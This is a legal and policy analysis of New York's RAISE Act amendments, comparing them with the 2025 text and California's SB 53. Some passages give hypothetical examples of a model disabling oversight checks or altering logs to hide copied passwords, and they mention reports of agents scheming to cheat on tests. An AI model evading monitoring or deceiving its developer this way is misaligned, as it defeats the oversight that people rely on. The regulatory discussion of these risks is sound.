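| 28 January | The Senate passes S8828 and sends it to the Assembly |
| 25 February | The Assembly substitutes S8828 for A9449, so that both chambers vote on the same bill |
| 11 March | The Assembly passes it |
| 20 March | The legislature delivers it to Hochul |
| 27 March | Hochul signs it as chapter 96 |

### The eight-day gap

The amending bill had to become law before 19 March, when the 2025 text was due to take effect. The sponsors knew about the deadline. Richling wrote in an email to the San Francisco Public Press that if the legislature missed it, "we" were "not doing our jobs correctly". The Assembly passed the bill eight days before the deadline, but the legislature delivered it to Hochul one day after, so the 2025 text would have taken effect first even if she had signed the bill immediately.

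The amending bill does not backdate the postponement, so on a literal reading the 2025 text was in force from 19 March through 26 March.

Lawyers had disagreed about the law's starting date even before the gap opened. Berman and Oberfield wrote in December that the law would be enforceable after 90 days. The law firm Alston & Bird published one version of an article that gave 19 March 2026 as the starting date and another that gave 1 January 2027. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the 2025 text as in force on 19 March. Cooley's analysis, dated four days after Hochul signed the amendments, gives the new starting date but doesn't mention the gap. No official appears to have discussed the gap publicly after it opened.

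A law firm's account of another New York law supports the literal reading. The Trapped at Work Act limits agreements that require workers to repay an employer if they leave. Hochul signed that act too, then signed amendments that narrowed it and postponed it to February 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Governor Hochul Signs Amended Trapped at Work Act* (2026) says that after the amendments, employers were "once again permitted" to make certain agreements. The phrase implies that the original act bound employers until the amendments became law, even though the legislature later postponed it. A court could take a different view.

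If the literal reading is right, a large developer that released a new frontier model on 23 March needed a published safety protocol and appropriate safeguards, and could not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The duties for models already on the market are less clear. The deployment limit presumably applied to them too, but the protocol was due "before deploying", and they had already been deployed. A company that discovered a theft of model weights on 26 March had 72 hours to report it, but the legal duty to do so ended the next day.

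The attorney general might still be able to sue over a violation from those eight days, with a penalty of up to $10 million. New York's General Construction Law preserves penalties incurred before a statute is repealed, but a court would have to decide whether that also covers a postponement. A developer could argue that the governor had announced the changes in December and that both chambers had passed them before 19 March. That would be a reason for the attorney general not to sue, but the original law was still in force during those eight days because the governor had not yet signed the amendments.

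## What the 2026 text requires instead: a published framework and a duty to follow it

From 1 January 2027, each large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the developer manages, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. The framework replaces the safety and security protocol of the 2025 text, but the safeguards duty and the deployment limit have no replacement. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also introduces a public report on each new model, confidential reports on internal use and a filing that identifies a company's owners.

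According to the legislature's findings, safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but no operative clause requires due care.

### Catastrophic risk

Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

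- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

This is wider than critical harm in several ways. The crash with 87 passengers that came up in the Assembly debate would now exceed the threshold if the model had caused it by one of these routes. Loss of control is a separate route. The drafters also dropped the three-part causation test for harm done by other people. *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, Gluck's chart for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that a developer's activities no longer have to be a "substantial factor" in the harm or make it a "probable consequence".

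The definition also excludes harm spread over many incidents, so if 60 customers each poisoned one person with a model's help, the deaths would probably not count. Its four named crimes replace a much broader category in the 2025 text.

The text also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model added nothing. The text also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

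The 2025 text used the term "critical harm" to define the risks a developer could not take, while the 2026 text uses "catastrophic risk" to define what a developer must write about and report.

### The ten subjects of the framework

The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" ten subjects. Six of them deal with standards, thresholds and administration:

- incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
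- defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model counts as substantially modified
- protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, by insiders as well as outsiders
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing the company so that staff carry out these processes

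The other four deal with mitigations and risks inside the company. The first is how the developer applies mitigations based on its assessment of a model against its thresholds. For example, a company might set two tiers for biology. A model that can explain published laboratory methods reaches the lower tier, and the company adds a filter for dangerous questions. A model that can guide a novice through growing a virus reaches the upper tier, and the company also restricts those functions to laboratories it has vetted.

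The 2026 text does not specify where to set the tiers or what a company must do at each one. A company that sets its thresholds high will need to apply mitigations less often. The 2025 text called for "reasonable" protections, but the 2026 section on frameworks has no similar word, so it gives officials no standard for judging whether a mitigation, such as a filter, is strong enough.

A developer must also describe how it reviews its assessments and the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. This is the closest the 2026 text comes to the safeguards duty. The developer decides what is adequate, and the text does not forbid a release after an unfavorable review. But the review must happen "as part of the decision to deploy", so checking filters for the first time a month after launch would be too late. The text does not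 define "extensively", which probably covers a whole company writing its software with the model but probably not ten engineers trying it out for a week.

The framework must also cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well mitigations work. For example, a developer might hire a security firm to spend two weeks trying to get weapons instructions past its filter. The text does not specify how often third parties must test, how much access they should have or how independent they must be. A developer could give them a very small role, though it is less clear that its framework could say it uses none. Gluck notes that the text requires neither an independent audit nor any specific test.

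The tenth subject the framework must explain is how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Such mechanisms might include a program that checks the model's actions, a limit on the files it can open or a rule that a person must approve certain steps. A model that writes code for its developer may have access to the systems that run these checks, and could disable one or hide what it has done. To reduce that risk, the developer could keep the monitoring program on machines the model cannot reach.

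Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. If a developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed passages for five years.

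The 2025 text also let officials see an almost unredacted copy of the framework on request. The 2026 text removes that right, although the attorney general might obtain the full framework by subpoena in an investigation under other laws.

### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Cooley notes that the 2025 text had no such requirement. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items requires the developer to describe the model's dangers, so a well-funded startup with less than $500 million in revenue can release a powerful model without publishing a risk assessment.

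A large frontier developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. Readers can use these summaries to check whether the developer followed its framework for a particular model. For example, they could see that a developer promised outside testing for every model in its framework but mentioned no outside testers in its report on the latest one.

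Companies can include the required information in a system card or model card, the technical document that many already publish with a model. They do not need anyone's approval. Because the report can come out at the same time as the model, the public may learn of a bad test result only once the model is available.

The summaries are also a poor substitute for the test records that the 2025 text required, because an outside laboratory could not repeat a test from a summary. But the public may learn from a published summary that a model failed a test, which the old records would not have shown them.

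### False and misleading statements

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Unlike the ban in the 2025 text, these bans are not limited to documents that the law requires, so they presumably also cover blog posts, interviews and testimony to legislators.

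The text exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its filter blocks every request for help with nerve agents, and someone later gets past it. If the company relied on careful tests, the exemption should protect it. If the chief executive sincerely believed the claim but nobody had tested the filter, the statement was made in good faith but probably wasn't reasonable.

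The 2025 text prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false statements, so the executive's sincere belief might have been a sufficient defense. The 2026 text is stricter on this point. It no longer mentions omissions, but leaving out an important fact can make a statement misleading.

### Confidential reports on internal use

The 2026 text defines "deploying" a model only as making it available to a third party, so a developer's own use no longer counts. A company could run its most capable model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report on it.

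The law deals with such models mainly through the framework and confidential reports. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send DIGIT a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can request a different reasonable schedule, but DIGIT has to agree. DWT advises companies to consider negotiating for less frequent summaries. The words "any assessment" suggest that a developer that made no assessment in a quarter would have nothing to send. The framework partly closes this gap, because a developer that describes regular internal assessments in its framework must carry them out.

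The office must restrict access to the summaries to authorized staff. It may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Gluck's chart describes the internal-use summary as part of the public transparency report, but under the bill it goes only to the office.

The clause that exempts these assessments from the state's freedom of information law refers to assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers the framework and the summaries in one section, and New York's drafters apparently moved the summaries without changing the reference. A journalist who asked for a summary could argue that the exemption does not cover it. The office could reply that the assessments come from the framework, which section 1421 requires, and that the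 law requires it to receive the summaries confidentially.

### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT. The text defines four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
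- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the item on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm. For example, a model doing ordinary programming work might alter a log to hide from its developer that it had copied passwords. The developer would have to report this if the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It would not have to report it if its researchers had set up the situation to test whether the model would deceive them, because the definition excludes tests designed to elicit the behavior. The other early warnings in the 2025 text no longer qualify on their own.

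A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties, but the text does not specify whether the actual harm in the second item must also be that large. If a model helps someone make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds but injures eight, the developer would be wise to report the incident.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to DIGIT, which must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. DIGIT can designate federal reporting standards that are at least as strict as New York's. A developer could then follow those standards and send the state a copy of each report.

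### The two texts side by side

This table compares the 2026 text with the New York State Senate's final print of the 2025 text.

| Subject | 2025 text | 2026 text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards duty | Appropriate safeguards before deployment | None | Deleted |
| Deployment limit | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Deleted |
| Content of the document | Reasonable protections, detailed testing procedure, responsible senior staff | Ten subjects in detail, but no standard for the protections | Weakened |
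| Following the document | Implement the protocol | Implement and comply with the framework | Kept |
| Report on each new model | None | Transparency report | New |
| Test records | Enough detail to replicate the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results | Weakened |
| Officials' access to the full document | On request | No such right | Deleted |
| Limits on internal use | Same as for release, with exceptions for development and testing | Only those in the developer's framework | Deleted |
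| Reports on internal use | None | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | New |
| False statements | No knowing falsehoods about required documents | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with a good-faith exception | Kept and widened |
| Reportable incidents | Critical harm and events showing increased risk | Mostly events that have caused harm | Weakened |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | Kept |
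| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
| Injunctions | Attorney general may seek one | Not mentioned | Deleted |
| Disclosure statement | None | Required in order to operate | New |

*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the act's core transparency requirements as "largely intact" and lists three changes: the revenue test for large developers, the lower penalties and the later starting date. "Largely intact" is a fair description of the duties to publish a safety document and report incidents, although the documents and incidents have changed. But the list omits the changes to the safeguards duty and the deployment limit, the two rules that set a limit on risk.

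### The conduct rules that remain

The words "implement" and "comply with" make the framework legally binding. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain threshold until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards, releasing such a model without the tests would break the law. A competitor that made no such promise could lawfully release an identical model. How strict the duty is therefore depends on how firmly each company words its framework.

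No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must list the company's names and addresses, three contact people and its main owners. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands.

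The ownership rules require much more disclosure from private companies than from public ones. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more, so it would list nobody if no owner held that much.

After a hearing, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that does not file or does not correct false information. Over a year, the penalty would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of any company large enough for the rule to apply. Filing is the only condition in the 2026 text that a large developer must meet to operate a model at all, and it does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

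### Penalties and the missing injunction

The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The penalty clause covers four failures: not publishing or sending a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with the framework. A developer that broke its framework when releasing three models might pay up to $7 million. The text does not say whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or several.

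The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, although DWT lists the penalties among the provisions that cover all frontier developers. A smaller company that hid an incident would break the law but face no penalty under this clause.

The clause also omits the attorney general's power to seek an injunction, which the 2025 text expressly granted. Gluck's chart lists "injunctive or declaratory relief" among the remedies, but neither the New York State Senate's copy of the Assembly bill she cites nor S8828 contains such a remedy. The penalty section in the California Legislature's text of SB 53 also provides only for monetary penalties. New York law does grant the power elsewhere, for example in the New York State Senate's *General Business (GBS) CHAPTER 20, ARTICLE 39-FF*, which expressly allows the attorney general to seek injunctions against violations of that article.

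Other laws probably fill much of the gap. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, as reproduced in Justia's *NY Exec L § 63* (2025), lets the attorney general ask a court to stop "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or persistent illegality in business. Under the section's definitions, persistent illegality includes carrying on any illegal conduct, such as leaving a required framework unpublished. "Repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, which could cover a single misleading statement on a website with many readers. The section also lets the attorney general issue subpoenas.

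A breach of the RAISE Act should count as illegality under section 63(12). In *State v. Stevens*, a New York court treated violations of state laws as sufficient. Lawyers have disputed whether section 63(12) is an independent ground for suing or only adds remedies when a defendant has broken another statute. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Quincy Bioscience Holding Company, Inc.*, in the Southern District of New York, the attorney general argued for the first reading and the company for the second, and the court acknowledged that earlier authority was divided. The dispute should not matter much here, since a developer that ignored its framework would have broken another statute, the RAISE Act.

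A developer could object that legislators removed the injunction on purpose when they replaced the 2025 text. The attorney general could answer with section 1424 of the 2026 text, which says the act does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". The attorney general's argument seems stronger, because section 63(12) already existed when the legislature voted, but no court has ruled on the question.

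Courts can use the section forcefully against small companies. In *People v HIGHUP CLOTHING LLC* (2025), a trial judge in the Supreme Court, New York County, permanently barred a company from illegal acts and ordered it dissolved because its founding documents gave the address of a woman with no connection to it. The company never appeared in court. The case confirms that a false filing with a state agency can lead to an injunction, but it is weak evidence of what a judge would do to a large AI developer that contested the facts.

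An injunction under section 63(12) would also require illegal conduct. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a release that violated the developer's own framework. If the framework allowed the release, the model's danger alone would not breach the RAISE Act.

The FAIR Business Practices Act, a consumer protection law that Hochul signed on the same day as the RAISE Act, might apply to that case. It extended section 349 of the general business law, which had covered only deceptive practices, to unfair and abusive ones. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349* reproduces the new version. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The attorney general can seek an injunction against someone who is "about to engage" in such a practice. Injuries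 to people other than consumers count, which matters because the victims of a biological weapon would probably not be the developer's customers.

This test resembles the ban on unreasonable risk that legislators removed from the RAISE Act, but it would be hard to use against a frontier model. The attorney general would have to show that the injury was likely, while the argument for regulating these models rests largely on disasters with a low or unknown probability. The developer could also point to the model's benefits for millions of users. The examples of unfair or abusive conduct in Arnold & Porter's *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act, Expanding State Enforcement Power* (2026) include student loan servicers that steer borrowers into costly plans and nursing homes that sue the relatives of dead residents. A court would have to extend the law far beyond these cases to block the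 release of an AI model.

Section 349 applies more easily to false statements. A developer that lied to its customers about its safeguards could face an injunction for deception. Customers injured by the lie could also sue under Section 349, although the RAISE Act gives them no right to sue over violations of the Act itself.

### Differences from SB 53

Much of the 2026 text is identical to California's law, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident and the ten subjects a framework must cover. The main difference in the framework requirement is wording that the sponsors won in December. New York requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each subject, where California's law says "describes how" the developer "approaches" it.

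According to an analysis of SB 53 for a California State Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. "Whether" suggests that a developer could comply by admitting that it does not do one of these things. That answer would be harder to give in New York, where developers must describe in detail how they handle each one. Gluck doubts that the change of verb matters, and suggests that at most it signals a somewhat greater expectation that companies put the processes into practice. The words "in detail" may have more effect. If a framework covered mitigations in only two vague sentences, the attorney general could argue that it was not a "compliant document" and seek a penalty.

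New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The gap can be wider in practice because New York's period can begin with a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whereas California's begins with discovery. Suppose a company's engineers find strong signs on 1 March that a model has deceived its monitors in a dangerous way, and confirm it on 8 March. New York's deadline would be 4 March, before the engineers had confirmed the deception. California's would be 16 March at the earliest, or 23 March if discovery means confirmation. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

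The remaining differences concern administration and scope.

| Subject | SB 53 | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer chooses another reasonable schedule | DIGIT must agree |
| Maximum penalty for later violations | $1 million | $3 million |
| Disclosure statement and fees | None | Required of large developers |
| General power to make rules | None | DIGIT has it |
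| Academic research at universities | No exemption | Exempt for New York institutions |
| Conflict with a federal contract | State law gives way | No rule |
| New local laws on catastrophic AI risk | State law overrides them | No rule |
| Specific protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

The lack of whistleblower rules matters more when a law relies on companies to describe their own conduct, because employees may be the only people who know a published account is false. California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone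 who uses it.

If a California employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The 2026 text has no equivalent, so a New York employee who learns that a company skipped a test promised in its framework has to rely on the state's general labor law.

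## Three views of what the law should demand

The 2026 text dropped the two rules that set a limit on risk, and people who follow AI policy disagree about whether that was a loss. Some think the law should forbid companies to deploy a model that is too dangerous. Others think it should make companies publish what they know and plan, but let them decide whether to deploy the model. A third group thinks states should not regulate frontier models at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, compared New York's bill with California's in July 2025 and concluded that their differences showed an unsettled debate over "what comes next in AI governance".

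One person can hold more than one of these views. Bores sponsored the deployment limit and accepted the disclosure law that replaced it. He then ran for Congress on a plan that included independent safety testing under federal law, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026).

### Forbidding dangerous deployment

The sponsors' main argument was about competition. Bores wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that a company feels pressure to skip safety steps when competitors do so and reach the market first. He added that developers do not set out to do harm, but that racing one another to release products "punishes them for being reasonable".

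Suppose two companies finish similar models in the same week, and each discovers that its model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. A proper fix would take two months. If only one company waits, it loses customers to the other, and the public faces the danger anyway. Both might accept the delay if each knew that the other had to accept it too. A promise gives little assurance, because either company can drop it when keeping it gets expensive. A ban that stops both from releasing their models before the fix removes the advantage of going first.

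Bores told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that developers had made safety commitments under President Biden and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but that "we saw behavior that didn't add up to those commitments". He said the bill held them to "even less than what they promised". In a March 2025 interview with City & State, he guessed that most of the large developers were "pretty close to clearing" the minimum standard it would set.

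That estimate suggests the rule would cost little, but it also leaves unclear what the rule would add. If the argument about competition is right, a legal minimum matters most later, when a company that now exceeds it comes under pressure to drop below it.

In a December interview with NPR (2025), shortly before the governor signed the act, Bores called California's law a "transparency standard" and New York's bill "the only pending real safety standard". Other supporters wanted legislators to act before a disaster. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI told IAPP that the bill would avoid repeating what happened with social media, on which legislators had passed nothing significant. The parents whose letter the Tech Oversight Project published made the same comparison and asked Hochul to keep the rule barring companies from releasing a dangerous system "until the issue is fixed".

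The parents overstated what the deployment limit covered. One of their examples was a model that encourages self-harm in minors, but the limit would have applied to such a model only if its conduct amounted to a serious crime and created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people.

Opponents objected that the bill held developers responsible for what other people did. "We do not hold a car manufacturer liable when a driver speeds," Hedger wrote to Hochul on behalf of NetChoice. CCIA (2025), a trade association of computer and communications companies, likewise argued that if a mechanic modifies an engine and it explodes, the mechanic is liable, not the engine's maker.

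Carmakers are not held responsible when drivers speed, but they must fit seatbelts, a comparison Gounardes himself made. The deployment limit also differed from ordinary liability, because it gave victims no right to sue and let the attorney general act before anyone was hurt. CCIA sent its letter on 3 June 2025, six days before legislators narrowed the bill's coverage of misuse by other people. The comparison with the mechanic is more persuasive for open models, because their developers cannot see what other people do to the models.

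Another objection is that the floor would not be shared by all developers. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions that promotes open models, complained on its campaign page, *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses*, that the bill left out smaller foreign developers, however capable their models were. This is partly right. The 2025 text applied to any frontier model operating in New York, wherever its developer was based, but only if the developer had spent more than $100 million on computing. A foreign company that trained a dangerous model for less could have sold it while a larger American competitor had to hold its own model back. The argument about competition is therefore strongest if the most dangerous models keep coming from the companies that spend the most.

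The sponsors have since gone further than either version of their law. *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 3 September 2026) cites reports of AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests and hacked companies. A related press release on the California State Senate website calls for the companies to negotiate an agreement among themselves and have third parties verify it, in addition to any legislation. This is in tension with Bores's earlier argument that companies break their promises, although outside verification would make a breach easier to detect.

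### Requiring disclosure

The fullest argument for disclosure comes from California. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group finished on 17 June 2025, five days after the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act.

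In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature and point to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Legislators who write a particular test into law now may therefore choose a bad one, and early choices like this are hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy", rules that produce the information needed to write better ones later.

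A law might, for example, make five companies publish how they test their models for dangerous biological knowledge and report any later incidents. After two years, legislators could compare the tests with the incidents and require the tests that had given useful warning. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a blueprint for this approach. But legislators need incidents to learn from, and the 2026 text requires few reports until someone has been hurt, so those in New York would have to rely mainly on the companies' accounts of their own tests.

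People on both sides can cite the California report, because it takes no position on any particular bill. In it, Bommasani and colleagues count modeling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, warn that some harms could be irreversible, and do not advise legislators to wait for a catastrophe. In *Sam Altman is Right*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) supported the original RAISE Act by quoting the report's warning that the opportunity to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely".

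Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". They recommend combining disclosure with incident reporting, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and legal protection for the evaluators. The 2026 text includes incident reporting, but it follows the advice about verification less closely than the advice about trust, since it has no specific protection for whistleblowers and lets each developer decide how much outside evaluation to use.

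The state may do some of the missing verification itself. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a Chinese-language news article, reported that Hochul announced a research center at Binghamton University on 10 November 2026. The center is to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The 2026 text gives outside evaluators no right to access a company's models, so the center may depend on the companies' cooperation.

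John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends disclosure because, he argues, AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a review of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, he calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" and says it holds developers to safety commitments. Bailey and Bores thus agree that a company's commitments should have legal force, but they differ over whether the state should also set its own limit.

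Bailey's argument counts against detailed rules, such as a list of required filters, more than against the deployment limit, which named no test or technology and would have applied to new kinds of model without amendment. Hochul, however, found the bill not specific enough, according to the approval memorandum that Berman and Oberfield quoted. If legislators had added detail to satisfy her, they would have produced the kind of rule that Bailey expects to go out of date. Supporters of disclosure can cite this dilemma as a reason to reject both detailed rules and general limits, but supporters of a ban can reply that courts have long applied general standards, such as reasonable care, to new technologies.

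Hochul and Tech:NYC also wanted New York to match California. Hochul said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country’s leading tech states", according to the news report *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. Tech:NYC said coordination gave companies "clearer expectations" while the federal government had not acted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks. It also lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

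Matching New York's law to SB 53 has a modest benefit. The 2025 text would have required more than SB 53, but a company could have obeyed both by publishing both sets of required documents and withholding any model that New York's law barred. It would have had to handle a second set of definitions and paperwork, and some of that remains under the 2026 text.

Brookings, another think tank, uses a version of the sponsors' argument to support disclosure. Its article on SB 53 notes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, and so levels the playing field. The law does this only in part, because every large developer has to publish a framework, but a careless one can publish a weak framework, follow it and still reach the market first.

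Critics of disclosure object that it leaves a company free to describe a danger accurately and release the model anyway. Defenders reply that other people will act on the information. Brookings expects transparency reports and risk assessments to become normal requirements when companies buy software, raise money or acquire one another. This commercial pressure is likely to be weakest for the harms the RAISE Act covers. A hospital buying a chatbot to schedule appointments has much more reason to ask whether it protects patient records than whether the same model could help a stranger make a nerve agent. For catastrophic risks, the most important readers are probably legislators and officials, who can change the rules.

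### Keeping states out of frontier regulation

In a letter to legislative leaders on 10 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) wrote that the bill put an "impossible burden on model developers to forecast the future". A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and its customers connect it to other software, retrain it and try things the developer has not imagined. The Alliance argued that if the law makes the developer answer for all of this, the developer bears risks that other people chose to take.

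The bill asked developers to foresee only critical harm, and it covered other people's misuse only where that was reasonably foreseeable. The Alliance answered that the bill rested on "untested concepts" of what a developer could foresee and prevent. The uncertainty was real, because no court had applied those concepts to a frontier model.

Developers were already looking for some of these dangers, though. In the New York State Senate's press release on the bill's passage, Gounardes cited OpenAI's finding that its newest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The Alliance called this kind of forecast impossible, but OpenAI made one without a law requiring it to. The finding shows that developers can anticipate the best-known dangers, but not that they can anticipate unfamiliar ones or judge how likely a known danger is to lead to an attack.

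The Alliance was most concerned about open models, whose developers lose control of them once the weights are public. It predicted that the bill would amount to a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state. It argued that developers would forbid New York companies to use their free models, and that startups would have to pay for commercial models or use older ones.

CCIA added that developers of open software normally use licenses that make users accept responsibility for what they do with it. The 3 June version of the bill would have voided terms that shifted liability in this way, but the sponsors removed that clause six days later. The Alliance's campaign page, written after the bill passed, also claims that the bill had no exception for research and development or for internal use. This is largely correct for internal use, but the definition of deployment exempted training,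 developing and evaluating a model.

Whether the bill would have banned large open models depends on how dangerous those models are. A developer could have published one that added little to what a criminal could learn elsewhere. As open models became more capable, the bill might have banned more of them, and their developers would have had fewer ways to reduce the risk than developers of closed models. The Alliance considers it unfair to hold developers responsible for what they cannot control. A supporter of the ban would argue that because developers cannot recall an open model, they should be more certain it is safe before releasing it.

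NetChoice also made a constitutional argument. Hedger wrote that the bill compelled speech by requiring companies to describe how they would reduce the risk of harm. He cited *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found a similar problem in a California law that made businesses give opinions on the possible harms of their websites. That court's rulings do not bind judges in New York. The argument also applies more to disclosure rules than to a ban, since an order not to deploy a model does not require a company to write anything. The 2026 text requires a framework on ten subjects and a report on each new model, so it is at least as vulnerable to this argument as the bill that Hedger opposed.

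Some opponents would regulate the uses of AI instead. The industry groups whose letter the R Street Institute published in May 2025 recommended rules aimed at "specific misuse of AI". Howell (2026) takes a more moderate position in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, also written for the American Enterprise Institute, arguing that managing risk in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing it in frontier models, and that developers should not have to do it alone. Regulating uses suits banks and hospitals, which already have regulators. It offers less protection against someone who uses a model at home to make a weapon, because no regulator supervises that person and the police may arrive only after the attack.

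The case for a single federal rule does not depend on how dangerous the models are. Hedger called AI a "quintessential instrument of interstate and international commerce" and predicted that a web of state laws would become an "untenable compliance nightmare". On the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* in October 2026, the economist Patrick McLaughlin compared the "50-state tollbooth problem" to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law is worth having only if it overrides state laws.

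The comparison with tollbooths exaggerates the problem if states copy one another's laws. A boat on the Rhine had to pay at every stop, but a company that meets the strictest state's rules has usually done most of what the other states require. The comparison is more accurate if states adopt different definitions or incompatible requirements.

Bores agreed that a national standard would be best, and told NPR that Congress could solve the patchwork problem by passing one. He objected to blocking state laws while Congress passed nothing. As of 4 November 2026, according to 張, Congress had still enacted no general rules for private AI systems. The White House and some leading companies had published a voluntary agreement instead. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation. Someone who accepts the sponsors' argument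 about competition would consider voluntary promises a poor substitute for a law.

### Where the developers stood

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the act when Hochul signed it in December 2025. By then she and the legislature had agreed to remove the deployment limit, so the companies were supporting a disclosure law. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, welcomed the fact that two of the largest states had enacted "AI transparency legislation". Both companies also called for federal legislation. Greg Brockman's donations to the super PAC that attacked Bores are not evidence of OpenAI's official position.

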